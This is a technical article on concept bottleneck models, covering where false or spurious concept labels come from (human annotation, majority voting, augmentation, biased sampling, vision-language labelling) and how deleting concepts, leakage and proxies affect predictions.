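# Wrong and spurious concept labels in concept bottleneck models: where they come from and what deleting them does to predictions

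## Concept bottleneck models and the ways their labels can be wrong

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a machine-learning model that predicts in two steps. It first predicts a set of concepts, which are properties of the input that a person can read and check, such as "has webbed feet". It then predicts the final label, such as a bird's species, from those concepts alone. Researchers built early versions for recognising faces and animals around 2009. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the current form and showed how to turn an ordinary neural network into a CBM by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept.

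Concept bottleneck models are appealing because a radiologist or a birdwatcher can see which concepts led to a prediction and dispute them. The drawback is that someone has to label the concepts in the training data. Those labels can be false, or true but irrelevant to the task, and a model that learns from them picks up the same faults. Repairing such a model often means deleting a concept, and the effect on predictions depends on the training method and the remaining concepts.

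### How a CBM works

Suppose the input x is a photograph of a mallard. The training data pair it with a vector c of k concept labels, such as 1 for webbed feet and 0 for red plumage, and a final label y, "mallard". The concept predictor g, usually a large image network, maps the photograph to a vector of predicted concepts, ĉ = g(x). The label predictor f then maps those predicted concepts to a species, ŷ = f(ĉ). In most CBMs, f is linear. It computes a weighted sum of the predicted concepts for each species and picks the species with the highest sum, so anyone can look up how much "webbed feet" counted towards "mallard".

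The predicted concepts are usually "soft". For webbed feet, g might output a probability of 0.8, or an unbounded score, where the training label is 1.

Training minimises two losses, or measures of error. The concept loss compares the predicted concepts with the recorded ones, and the label loss compares the predicted species with the recorded species. Neither loss compares the recorded concepts with the actual bird, so training treats false concept labels the same way as true ones.

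Five datasets recur in experiments on this problem:

- CUB, which Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011), in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, released with 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species and 312 binary attributes, usually appears in the version of Koh and colleagues, who took a majority vote within each species and kept 112 concepts.
- OAI is a collection of knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, of which Koh and colleagues used 36,369, with 10 concepts such as bone spurs and joint-space narrowing, to predict the severity of arthritis on a four-level scale.
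- CelebA consists of celebrity faces with labelled attributes such as hair colour, and blond men make up only 1,387 of its 162,770 training images, according to *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019).
- Derm7pt pairs images of skin lesions with the seven criteria of a checklist that dermatologists use to diagnose melanoma.
- Waterbirds consists of birds cut out of CUB and pasted onto land or water backgrounds, with 95% of waterbirds and 95% of landbirds on the matching background in training but only half of each in testing, as *Just Train Twice* (2021) sets out.

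### Three ways of training

Koh and colleagues compared three training methods, and the choice between them decides how a bad concept label reaches the final prediction.

Independent training fits the concept predictor g and the label predictor f separately. g learns to predict the recorded concepts from photographs. f learns to predict species from the recorded concepts, and receives the output of g only when the model is in use. A false label for webbed feet therefore distorts both the link that g learns between pixels and webbed feet and the weight that f places on webbed feet for each species.

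Sequential training fits g in the same way, but then fits f on the predictions of g. The false label now affects f only through g, and f can adapt to how well g predicts each concept. If g predicts webbed feet poorly, f can give that concept little weight.

Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising the label loss plus λ times the concept loss. When λ is close to zero, the model is an ordinary network whose "concepts" need not mean anything, and when λ is very large, it behaves like a sequential CBM. At values in between, the label loss also affects g, so the predicted concepts can differ from the recorded ones where that helps to identify the species.

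This freedom improves final accuracy on clean data but makes concept predictions more sensitive to wrong labels. In the CUB experiments of Koh and colleagues, the joint model misidentified about 20% of test birds, compared with 24% for the independent and sequential models and 17.5% for a standard network trained without concepts. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured the effect of wrong labels by corrupting training labels at random. At a corruption rate of 40% on CUB, concept accuracy fell from 96.5% to 85.4% under independent and sequential training, which share the same g, and from 92.4% to 57.3% under joint training. On AwA2, a dataset of animal photographs, the same corruption rate lowered the joint model's concept accuracy to 57.4%, but its accuracy on the final label fell only from 88.8% to 81.7%. Good final accuracy in a joint CBM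 is therefore weak evidence that its concept labels were correct.

### Errors in a cell, a column or a row

It helps to picture the concept labels as a table with one row per example and one column per concept. Here is an invented one:

| Photograph | Webbed feet | Red plumage | Water background | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Mallard on a pond | 1 | 0 | 1 | mallard |
| 2. Another mallard on a pond | 0 | 0 | 1 | mallard |
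| 3. Cardinal in a wood | 0 | 1 | 0 | cardinal |
| 4. Empty branch, no bird | 1 | 1 | 0 | cardinal |

The table has three faults. Photograph 2 has a false value for webbed feet, which is an error in one cell. The water background column is accurate, but the background is not part of the bird and should not be used to identify the species. Photograph 4 shows no bird, so nothing in its row is worth keeping.

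In *Editable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Hu, Ren and colleagues (2024) repair each kind of fault differently. If a single cell is wrong, they correct that label and keep everything else. They give the example of medical imaging, where scans are expensive to collect and discarding one over a single wrong annotation would be wasteful. If a whole column is bad, they delete that concept from every example. If a row is bad, because the example is erroneous or was deliberately poisoned, they remove the example. In *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026) extend the method so that rows can also be added as new data arrive.

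Deleting concept columns changes the model more than the other two repairs do. Correcting a cell changes one term in the concept loss, and dropping a row removes one example from both losses, but in either case the retrained model still has k concepts between input and label. Deleting t columns leaves g with k − t outputs and f with k − t inputs. The retrained f has to rely on the remaining concepts for every photograph, including those whose labels were never in doubt.

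### Mislabelled and spurious concepts

Someone might delete a concept's column because the concept is mislabelled or because it is spurious. A mislabelled concept has false values for some or all examples. A spurious concept predicts the final label in the training data but has no proper bearing on it. Hu and colleagues treat both as grounds for deletion, and their mathematics is the same in either case. The difference matters for repair, because relabelling can fix a mislabelled concept that belongs in the model but can't help with a spurious one like "water background" if its value is already right in every row.

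The Waterbirds dataset shows why a model would rely on such a concept. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) reports that 3,498 of the 4,795 training images show landbirds on land and 1,057 show waterbirds on water. Predicting the class from the background alone would therefore be correct for 95% of the training images. It would be correct for only half of the test images, because each class in the test set is split evenly between the two backgrounds.

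A bottleneck gives some protection against misleading backgrounds, provided that the background is not itself a concept. Koh and colleagues pasted each CUB species onto its own type of background, then shuffled the pairings at test time. The standard network misclassified 63% of the test birds, and the CBMs misclassified 48% to 50%. The researchers attribute the difference to species sharing concepts. Black wings, for example, appear against many backgrounds, so g is less likely to learn to associate them with any one of them. Adding "water background" to the concept list removes that protection because it gives f direct access to the background.

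Deciding whether a concept is spurious requires a judgement about the task, which the data alone cannot settle. A concept can be legitimate without causing the outcome. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling in an arthritic knee, which does not cause arthritis but which a model may reasonably use as a sign of it. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, leave the decision to a domain expert, who marks each concept to keep or remove. They allow that an expert may keep a "spurious" concept because they expect it to continue working in practice. Each decision applies to the whole task, so their scheme does not directly handle a concept that is legitimate for some classes and spurious for others. Judgements can also change over time. Lin and colleagues mention concepts that a model once relied on and that people later consider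 discriminatory.

### Leakage and proxy concepts

Leakage is information that a predicted concept carries beyond its stated meaning. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) defines it using mutual information, I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If the predicted concept ĉ reveals more about the final label y than the true concept c does, so that I(ĉ; y) > I(c; y), the surplus is leakage from the task. The same comparison between pairs of concepts gives leakage from one concept into another.

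Joint training encourages leakage, but leakage can also occur with sequential training. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a CBM to tell odd from even handwritten digits using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5", on data that contained no fours or fives. The true concept labels were all zero, so they could support predictions no better than chance, yet the model reached 69% accuracy. A soft prediction depends on how far an image lies from the concept's boundary, and that distance helps identify which other digit the image shows. According to Parisini and colleagues, a CBM has no leakage by definition if it is trained independently and passes only zeros and ones to f. Mahinpei and colleagues are less confident that using zeros and ones prevents leakage, because they found that even a modest number of meaningless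 binary concepts could capture much of the structure of the data.

Most of this literature treats leakage as a defect, but Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that some leakage is benign, so long as the model still responds properly when a person corrects its concepts. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, the paper argues, and a model with an incomplete list cannot be accurate without leakage. For instance, reptiles are hard to identify from a list without "scales". This argument applies to deletion because every deleted concept leaves the list less complete. But leakage is more worrying when the deleted concept was spurious, since it may bring back the information the deletion was meant to remove.

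A proxy concept is a remaining concept that correlates with a deleted one and can stand in for it. The idea is familiar from fairness research. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) explains that removing gender from a model's inputs does not remove all information about gender, because other features, such as the names on résumés, encode it too. *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (Tong, Salaun and colleagues, 2026) looked for proxies by training a CBM to predict gender and examining the concepts with the largest weights. These included expected concepts such as "a necktie" and "a blouse", but also "clay" and "a mat", which would be hard to spot as proxies by reading the concept list.

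Proxies and leakage can have the same effect, but they are separate mechanisms. A proxy relies on correlation between the true concepts, so it works even if every concept is predicted perfectly, while leakage needs no such correlation. Mahinpei and colleagues built a toy task that depended on three statistically independent concepts and left one of them out. A network given the true labels of the other two had an AUC of 0.875 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A jointly trained CBM with the same two concepts reached 0.999. Neither concept could be a proxy for the missing one, so the extra information must have come through leakage.

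### Test-time intervention and changes to the training data

A user can also correct a wrong concept while the model is in use. In this test-time intervention, the user replaces the predicted concept for one input with its true value, and f recomputes the final label. Koh and colleagues simulated this on the knee X-rays. Correcting just two concepts per X-ray cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 of a grade. Interventions worked best on independently trained models, whose f had learned from recorded concepts. On a joint model with a very small λ, interventions made predictions slightly worse.

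An intervention changes one prediction but not the model's parameters. If g misses webbed feet because of false labels in the training data, it will miss them again in the next photograph. Hu and colleagues make this distinction, and Enouen and Galhotra raise the same objection to relying on test-time fixes. Even correcting every concept does not fully make up for bad training data, because f has learned the wrong weights. In the CUB experiments of Park and colleagues, a model trained on clean labels reached 99.8% accuracy once a user had corrected every concept. A model trained with 40% corruption reached only 53.1% after the same corrections, well below the clean model's 74.3% without any.

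Intervention cannot fix an error caused by a spurious concept when the concept's value is predicted correctly. Suppose a CBM with a "water background" concept is given a photograph of a duck standing in a wood. It correctly predicts that there is no water and, largely for that reason, classifies the duck as a landbird. A user who checks that concept will find nothing to correct, because the fault lies in the weight that f gives it. Changing that weight for every future photograph requires either editing f directly or removing the concept from the training data and retraining the model.

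## How human annotation and data collection produce wrong labels

Most false concept labels arise when a person annotates an image. *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan et al., 2023) attributes disagreement between annotators to four causes: too little information in the data or the instructions, too little expertise, accidental mistakes, and tasks that depend on subjective judgement. Concept labelling is prone to all four because it requires so many labels, about 3.7 million in the original CUB dataset alone.

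Concept labels may also be checked less than final labels. For the OAI knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues report that two radiologists graded the overall severity of arthritis and a third settled many of their disagreements. Two readers also assessed joint-space narrowing, but a single reader recorded the other concepts.

Many studies measure agreement between annotators with a statistic called kappa, which is 1 when they always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. Kappa doesn't measure whether the labels are correct, so two annotators who share a misconception can still score 1.

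### Slips and fatigue

A slip is a mistake that the annotator would probably correct on a second look. We can estimate how often slips happen by asking the same person to label the same images twice. In *Improvement of Mucosal Lesion Diagnosis with Machine Learning*, one investigator recorded the colour, shape and other characteristics of mouth lesions, then re-examined 30 of the lesions a month later. Kappa between the two rounds was 0.87. The investigator had earlier reached a kappa of 0.92 with two experts in a calibration exercise, so lack of skill is unlikely to explain the inconsistency.

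Some annotation errors are omissions. In *Variability between human experts and artificial intelligence in identification of anatomical structures*, experts marked structures on ultrasound scans, and the researchers counted every unmarked structure as absent. An expert who forgot to mark an artery therefore produced the same record as one who looked and found none. Written descriptions create a similar ambiguity. In *Multi-Dataset Diagnostic Utility of Clinical Visual Concepts in AI Systems for Dermatology*, Wermelinger, Lionetti and colleagues (2026) took some of the concept labels for SkinLex, their dataset of skin conditions, from experts' captions. They warn that captions emphasise what is present. A concept that the expert didn't mention can get the same 0 as one that the expert ruled out.

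Tired annotators presumably make more mistakes. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists fatigue among the causes of false concept labels but does not measure its effect. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins, Raman and colleagues, 2023) reports that CUB's original annotations do not record who labelled what, so nobody can check whether an annotator's accuracy fell over time.

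### Vague and subjective concepts

Some concepts have no clear boundary between present and absent. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (Wu, Bezold and colleagues, 2022), two annotators independently labeled 1,000 CelebA faces for all 40 of the dataset's attributes. They disagreed on 3 images for eyeglasses, but on 490 for "pointy nose" and 512 for "high cheekbones", about the rate expected from random guessing. Only 12 of the 40 attributes reached 95% agreement.

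Better definitions would settle some of these cases. All three disputes about eyeglasses involved people wearing them on top of their heads, and most disputes about hats involved scarves, visors and similar items. "Pointy nose" is harder to fix, because any definition would have to set an arbitrary cut-off on a continuous scale.

Wu and colleagues also looked for contradictions within CelebA's labels, using 5,068 pairs of images that show the same photograph. The two copies had different labels for "pointy nose" in 860 pairs and for eyeglasses in 10. For "high cheekbones" they differed in only 343 pairs, or 7%, even though the two new annotators had agreed on it no better than chance. The original annotators may have followed a consistent rule of their own, or one person may have labelled both copies. CelebA's creators wrote only that a professional labelling company did the work. *Gendered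 Double Standards in CelebA* (2026) reports that the documentation gives little information about who assigned the labels or how they resolved ambiguous cases. A concept's labels can therefore be consistent enough for g to learn without matching what a user understands by the concept's name.

### Differences in expertise

A single crowdworker without birding expertise labelled each CUB photograph. Koh and colleagues note that some workers called bellies red while others called them rufous, a reddish brown. Training helps with this kind of disagreement. *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence* found that people agreed more on whether moisture had softened the skin around a wound when they had relevant training and a good amount of self-confidence.

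Experts disagree too, for example about dermatology concepts like those in Derm7pt. *Agreement Between Experts and an Untrained Crowd for Identifying Dermoscopic Features* reports that dermatologists have two competing vocabularies for the structures they see through a dermatoscope, a magnifier with its own light. *Exploring Small-Diameter Melanomas* compared six dermatologists with a seventh who had more than 20 years of experience. On atypical pigment network, a feature that is also on the Derm7pt checklist, four of the six reached moderate agreement with the seventh (a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60), and the other two scored lower.

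Annotators can still disagree after training together. In *Issues in Melanoma Detection*, three annotators practised together until their agreement reached at least 70%, then labelled three features of skin lesions independently. Their kappa was 0.64, and a third person had to settle each disagreement. Estimates like these are rough because in most studies of agreement in dermoscopy, each observer assessed fewer than 50 cases (Rodríguez-Lomba, Lozano-Masdemont and colleagues, 2022, *Concordance analysis of dermoscopic features between five observers*).

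Sylolypavan and colleagues found only fair agreement (kappa = 0.383) among 11 highly experienced intensive-care consultants at one Glasgow hospital. Each consultant rated the severity of the same 60 patient records on a five-point scale, using the same six variables, such as heart rate. They were rating a final label rather than concepts. The researchers conclude that there may not always be a "super expert" whose labels can serve as the standard.

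### Concepts hidden in the image

Annotators also have to label features that are not visible in the photograph. A nest may hide a bird's legs, and a head-on photograph may not show its tail. CUB's annotators could mark a feature as not visible, or rate their answer as guessing, probable or definite. But they gave one rating for a whole group of concepts, such as all the possible wing colours, so the rating does not show which colours they doubted.

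To build a dataset called CUB-S, Collins and colleagues asked 89 online participants to each label two photographs for all 28 groups of concepts, dragging bars to show how probable each option was. On average, the participants underestimated the probability of unlikely options and overestimated that of likely ones, and their most common answers were 0 and 100. They also rarely chose the obscure colour "buff", even when it was appropriate.

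These results probably understate the participants' accuracy. Trained models had misclassified about half of the photographs. The researchers also judged the answers against CUB's average labels for each species, which they caution are not definitive. Some apparent errors may be accurate descriptions of an unusual bird.

When an annotator marks a feature as not visible, its concept label still needs a numerical value. For training on CUB, Koh and colleagues gave a bird with hidden legs its species' usual value for leg colour, but in simulated test-time interventions they set hidden concepts to 0 whatever the species. Wu and colleagues propose a third value, "information not visible", for cases such as a mouth behind a microphone.

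### How many CelebA labels are false

Disagreement shows that some labels must be wrong, but not how many. In *MAAD-Face* (2020), human evaluators judged about 85% of CelebA's labels to be correct. Wu and colleagues looked more closely at the 12 attributes that their annotators had labelled most consistently. For each attribute they checked at least 500 images labelled "true" and 500 labelled "false", and two people discussed any disagreement until they reached a consensus. Six of the attributes show the range of results:

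| Attribute | Wrong among "true" labels | Wrong among "false" labels |
|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 3.0% | 0.4% |
| Bald | 43.4% | 0.4% |
| Goatee | 57.4% | 1.0% |
| Wearing necklace | 55.8% | 5.4% |
| No beard | 1.2% | 39.2% |
| Mouth slightly open | 1.6% | 20.9% |

Overall accuracy hides this imbalance. Only about 3% of the images in the duplicate pairs are labeled "bald", so the baldness column would be about 98% correct even though more than two-fifths of its positive labels are wrong.

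Wu and colleagues don't know how the company assigned the labels, so they can only guess what caused the errors. They suspect ambiguous definitions for baldness and very short facial hair for goatees. For necklaces, they suggest that the original annotators saw the whole photograph, whereas the auditors saw only the cropped face. If so, many necklace labels are true of the person but false of the cropped image.

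### Cropping and other image changes during training

Cropping can also make labels false during training. Researchers usually augment their training images, altering each one at random every time they use it, so that the model learns not to depend on exact position or lighting. Koh and colleagues cropped and mirrored their CUB photographs and shifted the colours, and Park and colleagues did the same with CUB and AwA2. These changes rarely make the final label wrong, since a mallard with its tail cropped off is still a mallard. But if the recorded concepts include the shape of the tail, g is trained to predict a shape that the image no longer shows.

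Penaloza and colleagues argue that augmentation makes some mislabelling inevitable, even if every original label is correct. Their example is a photograph of a bird with white underparts. A conventionally trained CBM gave this concept a probability of 1.00 both before and after they cropped the image. When they covered the underparts with a block, the probability fell to 0.01. That prediction is reasonable for the altered image, but in training the label would still be 1, so the concept loss would penalise the model. The researchers do not measure how often augmentation removes a concept. The rate presumably depends on how tight the crops are and how small the body part is. Shifting the colours could cause similar errors for a concept such as a red belly.

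Checking the concept table will not reveal the errors that cropping introduces, because the table is correct. The training code could instead cut less from each image, or change a label when a crop removes the relevant part. CUB records the positions of 15 body parts, so the code could detect such removals for many of its concepts.

### Majority voting on CUB

A common way to reduce annotation errors is to combine labels from several people. The framework in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) shows which errors this can remove. It treats label error as the sum of three parts: the difficulty of the item, the annotator's stable tendencies, and noise that varies from one session to the next. Combining many people's labels for one photograph averages out the noise, and also the tendencies if they differ from person to person. The error due to difficulty remains, because if a wing is blurred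 in the photograph, every annotator sees the same blur.

CUB has only one annotator per photograph, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote across the photographs of each species. If more than half of them had the label "black wings", they gave that label to every photograph of the species. They then dropped any concept present in fewer than 10 species. The vote averages over different birds as well as different annotators.

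Suppose there are 100 photographs of one species, and the annotators recorded black wings in 60 of them. After the vote, all 100 have the label 1. Whether the labels have improved depends on why the other 40 had a 0:

| Reason for the 40 zeros | False labels before the vote | False labels after the vote |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 birds have black wings, and 40 annotators made mistakes | 40 | 0 |
| 40 of the birds are females with brown wings | 0 | 40 |
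| 25 birds have brown wings, and 15 annotators made mistakes | 15 | 25 |

The count is 60 to 40 in every case, so the vote cannot distinguish between the cases. The errors it introduces are also more harmful than random ones, which push g in no consistent direction. If every brown-winged female has the same false label, g learns to label brown wings on this species as black.

Koh and colleagues acknowledge exceptions due to hidden parts, sex and age, but consider the approximation mostly true for CUB. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) compared the voted labels with the original annotations and found that the two matched in only about 82% of cases, rising to just 84% for annotations marked "definite". They infer that the mismatch is structural and does not come mainly from unsure annotators. This inference may not hold,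 because people can be confident and wrong, as the CUB-S participants often were. The remaining mismatch includes both errors that the vote introduced and errors that it corrected, and the comparison cannot separate them.

Voting also lets g predict every concept correctly by recognising the species, without using the relevant body part, because all photographs of a species have the same concept labels. Saralajew and colleagues found evidence of this in models that could use only a small patch of the image for each concept. These models relied on the bird's head to predict concepts about its body, wings and tail. High concept accuracy on CUB therefore doesn't show that a model uses the relevant body parts. The CBMs of Koh and colleagues predicted about 97% of the voted labels correctly, although only 82% of those labels match the annotators' records of each photograph. According to Saralajew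 and colleagues, a model can score that high only by inferring what is typical of the species.

Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers to identify species from the original annotations alone, and the best one was right 37.5% of the time, whereas widely used CBMs exceed 70%. Anyone repairing CUB has to choose between these original labels, which are noisy but describe the photograph, and tidier ones that describe the species.

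Majority voting can also work poorly when every annotator judges the same case. Sylolypavan and colleagues found that majority votes among their consultants consistently led to suboptimal models. They usually got the best results by first excluding consultants whose ratings a model could not learn to reproduce.

### Biased sampling

A correctly labeled concept becomes spurious when the way people collect examples makes it more strongly correlated with the final label in the dataset than it is where the model will be used. For instance, if someone photographs ducks only at ponds, water will predict ducks almost perfectly in their dataset.

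The Waterbirds dataset has an extreme version of this bias by design, which comes entirely from how its birds were paired with backgrounds. In the training set, 23% of all images show waterbirds, but about 85% of images with a water background do. In the test set, waterbirds are equally common on water and land backgrounds.

Medical datasets can acquire similar links when researchers pool images from different clinics. SkinLex combines four sources. One of them, PASSION, contains images of skin conditions from sub-Saharan Africa and supplies 19% of the dataset's images but 92.4% of those labelled with excoriation, or scratch marks. Excoriation is a real clinical sign, and its labels may all be correct. But if PASSION also has an unusual mix of diagnoses, excoriation will predict those diagnoses partly because it indicates the image's source. That link could fail at a clinic elsewhere. Wermelinger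 and colleagues do not test for this effect, but they warn that combining sources probably introduces hidden subgroups.

Solving this problem requires adding images of the combinations the dataset lacks, such as ducks on land or scratched skin photographed at other clinics. Hiring more annotators or collecting more images in the same way would not solve it.

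## Labels and concept lists supplied by other models

Most datasets have no concept labels, and paying people to produce them is expensive. Since 2023, several research groups have built CBMs without human concept annotators. A language model writes the concept list, and a vision-language model (VLM), trained on images and text, judges whether each concept appears in an image, with either a score or a yes-or-no answer. Models rather than people can then introduce errors, in both the list and the labels.

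### How the pipeline works

Suppose a researcher has photographs of birds with no labels except the species. The pipeline has three steps:

1. The researcher asks a language model such as ChatGPT which visual features identify each species. For the mallard, it might list "green head" and "yellow bill". Pooling the answers for all species gives the concept list.
2. A VLM scores or labels the training photographs for the concepts on the list.
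3. The researcher trains a CBM on the result, usually sequentially. The concept predictor g learns to reproduce the VLM's output, and the label predictor f then learns to predict the species from the output of g. A penalty often pushes most of f's weights to zero, so that each species depends on only a few concepts.

The resulting lists can be long. For CUB, Koh and colleagues used 112 concepts. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Barbiero and colleagues, 2026) counts 370 in Label-free CBM, 723 in VLG-CBM and at least 2,000 in LaBo, three well-known versions of this pipeline.

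### Similarity scores and detected boxes

Label-free CBM, LaBo and Post-hoc CBM all use CLIP, a VLM. CLIP converts an image x and a concept's description t into vectors, called embeddings, in the same space. The concept's score is the cosine similarity between them, cos(E_image(x), E_text(t)), which is higher when the vectors point in more similar directions. Label-free CBM trains g to reproduce these scores. LaBo and Post-hoc CBM pass the scores straight to f, so CLIP serves as g and has to run on every new image.

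A similarity score measures how well the whole image matches the whole phrase, so it can be high even when the concept is absent. A yellow bird with a black bill, for example, might score highly for "yellow bill". The scores also have no natural cut-off above which a concept counts as present. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) add in *VLG-CBM* that CLIP's image and text embeddings are poorly aligned, which lets the scores carry unintended information.

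VLG-CBM labels concepts with an object detector called Grounding DINO. The detector takes a list of phrases and draws a box around each match in the image, with a confidence value. A concept gets the label 1 if at least one of its boxes has a confidence above 0.15, and 0 otherwise. A person can check the boxes to see which part of the image the detector matched to a phrase such as "yellow bill".

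Srivastava and colleagues compared the detector's labels with CUB's. At this low threshold, the detector found 97% of the concepts that were present, but about 28% of its positive labels were wrong. Raising the threshold to 0.20 reduced the share of concepts found to 87% and barely changed the share of positive labels that were wrong.

VLG-CBM also creates false negatives, because the detector searches each image only for the concepts that the language model listed for that image's class. Suppose the language model lists "webbed feet" for geese but omits it for mallards. Every mallard then gets a 0 for webbed feet, even when its photograph clearly shows them. The label then partly indicates that the bird is a goose, and g can learn to predict it by recognising geese. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as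 a source of leakage. In that paper's method, a multimodal language model labels up to about 1,000 images per concept, drawn from across the classes. The concept loss ignores any image that the model has not labelled for a concept, instead of treating the missing label as a 0.

Cropping an image during training can remove a labelled concept, and the boxes help correct the label when this happens. VLG-CBM crops some images to a detected box and changes the label to match. However, the new label marks only that box's concept as present, so a crop showing a blue head could get a 0 for a beak that is also visible.

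### Bad concept lists

A concept list can be bad even if every label is correct. Debole and colleagues give examples from the published CUB lists of Label-free CBM, LaBo and VLG-CBM. Some concepts have nothing to do with birds, such as "a Mohs hardness of 10" (a property of minerals) and "a trackpad or mouse". Others are true of birds but can't be seen in a photograph, such as "loud, rasping voice".

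These concepts had survived each method's own filters. VLG-CBM's filter removes a concept only if the detector finds it in none of the training images, so one false detection among thousands of photographs is enough to keep "a loud, melodious song" on the list.

Bad concepts can still influence predictions, because the label predictor f gives weight to any score that helps tell species apart. In one example from Srivastava and colleagues, the five concepts that contributed most to LaBo's prediction included "one of the most beautiful north american songbirds".

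High final accuracy does not show that a list is good, and Srivastava and colleagues prove a theorem that explains why. Suppose an image network turns each photograph into d numbers, z, and a linear classifier with weights w would work well on z. Now replace the concepts with k meaningless scores, each of which is a randomly weighted sum of the numbers in z. A linear f that sees only these scores can approximate the original classifier with an expected squared error of at most

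λ_max (1 − k/d) ‖w‖²

where λ_max is the largest variance of z in any direction. The bound shrinks as the list grows, and the error is zero once k reaches d, because f then has enough scores to recover z exactly. A CBM with several hundred nonsense concepts can therefore be as accurate as a model without a bottleneck.

Limiting how many concepts f may use for each species makes it harder to get accurate predictions from random scores, but does not always prevent it. Srivastava and colleagues allowed an average of five. On CUB, with an image network already trained to recognise the species, 512 random scores gave 68.9% accuracy, compared with 53.5% for Label-free CBM and 75.8% for VLG-CBM. With CLIP as the image network, random scores gave 25.4%, compared with 31.4% for Label-free CBM, 42.0% for LaBo and 60.4% for VLG-CBM.

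De Santis and colleagues first train an ordinary network and extract the features it has learned, rather than asking a language model to guess which concepts will be useful. GPT-4.1 then names each feature after seeing ten images that activate it strongly and ten that do not. Concepts found this way are more likely to be visible and useful for the task, but they can still be spurious, since a network trained on Waterbirds would presumably have learned a feature for water.

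### Bad labels for good concepts

False labels for a sensible concept such as "yellow bill" can be corrected, but a concept that images can't show, such as "loud, rasping voice", has to be deleted.

VLMs can also produce false labels by hallucinating, which means reporting something that the image does not contain. The wording of a question can cause false labels too. In *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that misleading text overrode the visual evidence more effectively than changes to the image did.

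VLMs can also take shortcuts, such as inferring webbed feet from the presence of water. These shortcuts are hard to notice because the resulting labels are often correct. A CBM can learn similar shortcuts even from accurate labels, because image-level labels record whether a concept is present but not where. In *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026) show a model that correctly predicted "leg" for a photograph of a cat, although the evidence it used was strongest in the background.

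### How VLM labels compare with expert labels

To measure the effect of bad labels separately from that of bad concept lists, Debole and colleagues gave every method the dataset's own concept list, lightly reworded, so that each concept had a reference label for comparison. An earlier version of the study, by Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), reports the same main results.

The study used three datasets. The task for CUB was to identify the bird species from 112 concepts, and the task for CelebA was to predict the celebrity's recorded gender from the other 39 attributes. Shapes3d consists of computer-generated scenes with 42 concepts, such as "red floor" and "cube shaped object", and the task was to say whether the scene contains a red pill-shaped object.

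The researchers first compared the labels from three VLMs with the reference labels. CLIP and Grounding DINO worked as described above, although CLIP's scores had to be converted to yes or no. The researchers did this by fitting a cut-off for each concept to some of the reference labels, which gave CLIP an advantage. The third VLM, LLaVA-Phi3, answered a yes-or-no question about each concept, and the researchers recorded a 0 if it twice failed to give a usable answer. Each cell shows average precision, then average recall:

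| VLM | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

A VLM's label can differ from the dataset's because the dataset's label is wrong. Wu and colleagues found in their audit that many of CelebA's labels are false. CUB's labels describe the species rather than the individual bird, so a VLM that correctly labels an unusual bird's wings as brown would be marked wrong.

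Shapes3d does not have this problem, because its labels come from the program that drew the scenes, but the VLMs did worst on it. Debole and colleagues suspect that synthetic scenes differ too much from the VLMs' training images. The wording of the concepts may also contribute. The list has eight sizes, including "slightly big", "big" and "very big", and a person who saw only one scene could not reliably tell them apart either.

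Grounding DINO's precision of 0.97 on CUB is much higher than the 0.72 that Srivastava and colleagues measured. Different ways of averaging may explain part of the gap. The detector may also have searched each photograph only for concepts that the reference labels assign to the bird's species, which would rule out most false positives.

The researchers then trained Label-free CBM, LaBo and VLG-CBM, along with two simpler models for comparison: a CBM trained on the reference labels and one trained on LLaVA-Phi3's answers. Each cell shows the F1 score for the final label, then the AUC for the concepts. Both have a maximum of 1:

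| Model | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM with reference labels | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.95 / 0.75 | 0.69 / 0.91 |
| CBM with LLaVA-Phi3 labels | 0.54 / 0.17 | 0.95 / 0.51 | 0.66 / 0.43 |
| LaBo | 0.76 / 0.31 | 0.97 / 0.38 | 0.27 / 0.25 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.96 / 0.31 | 0.99 / 0.41 | 0.68 / 0.25 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.52 / 0.24 | 0.98 / 0.32 | 0.60 / 0.79 |

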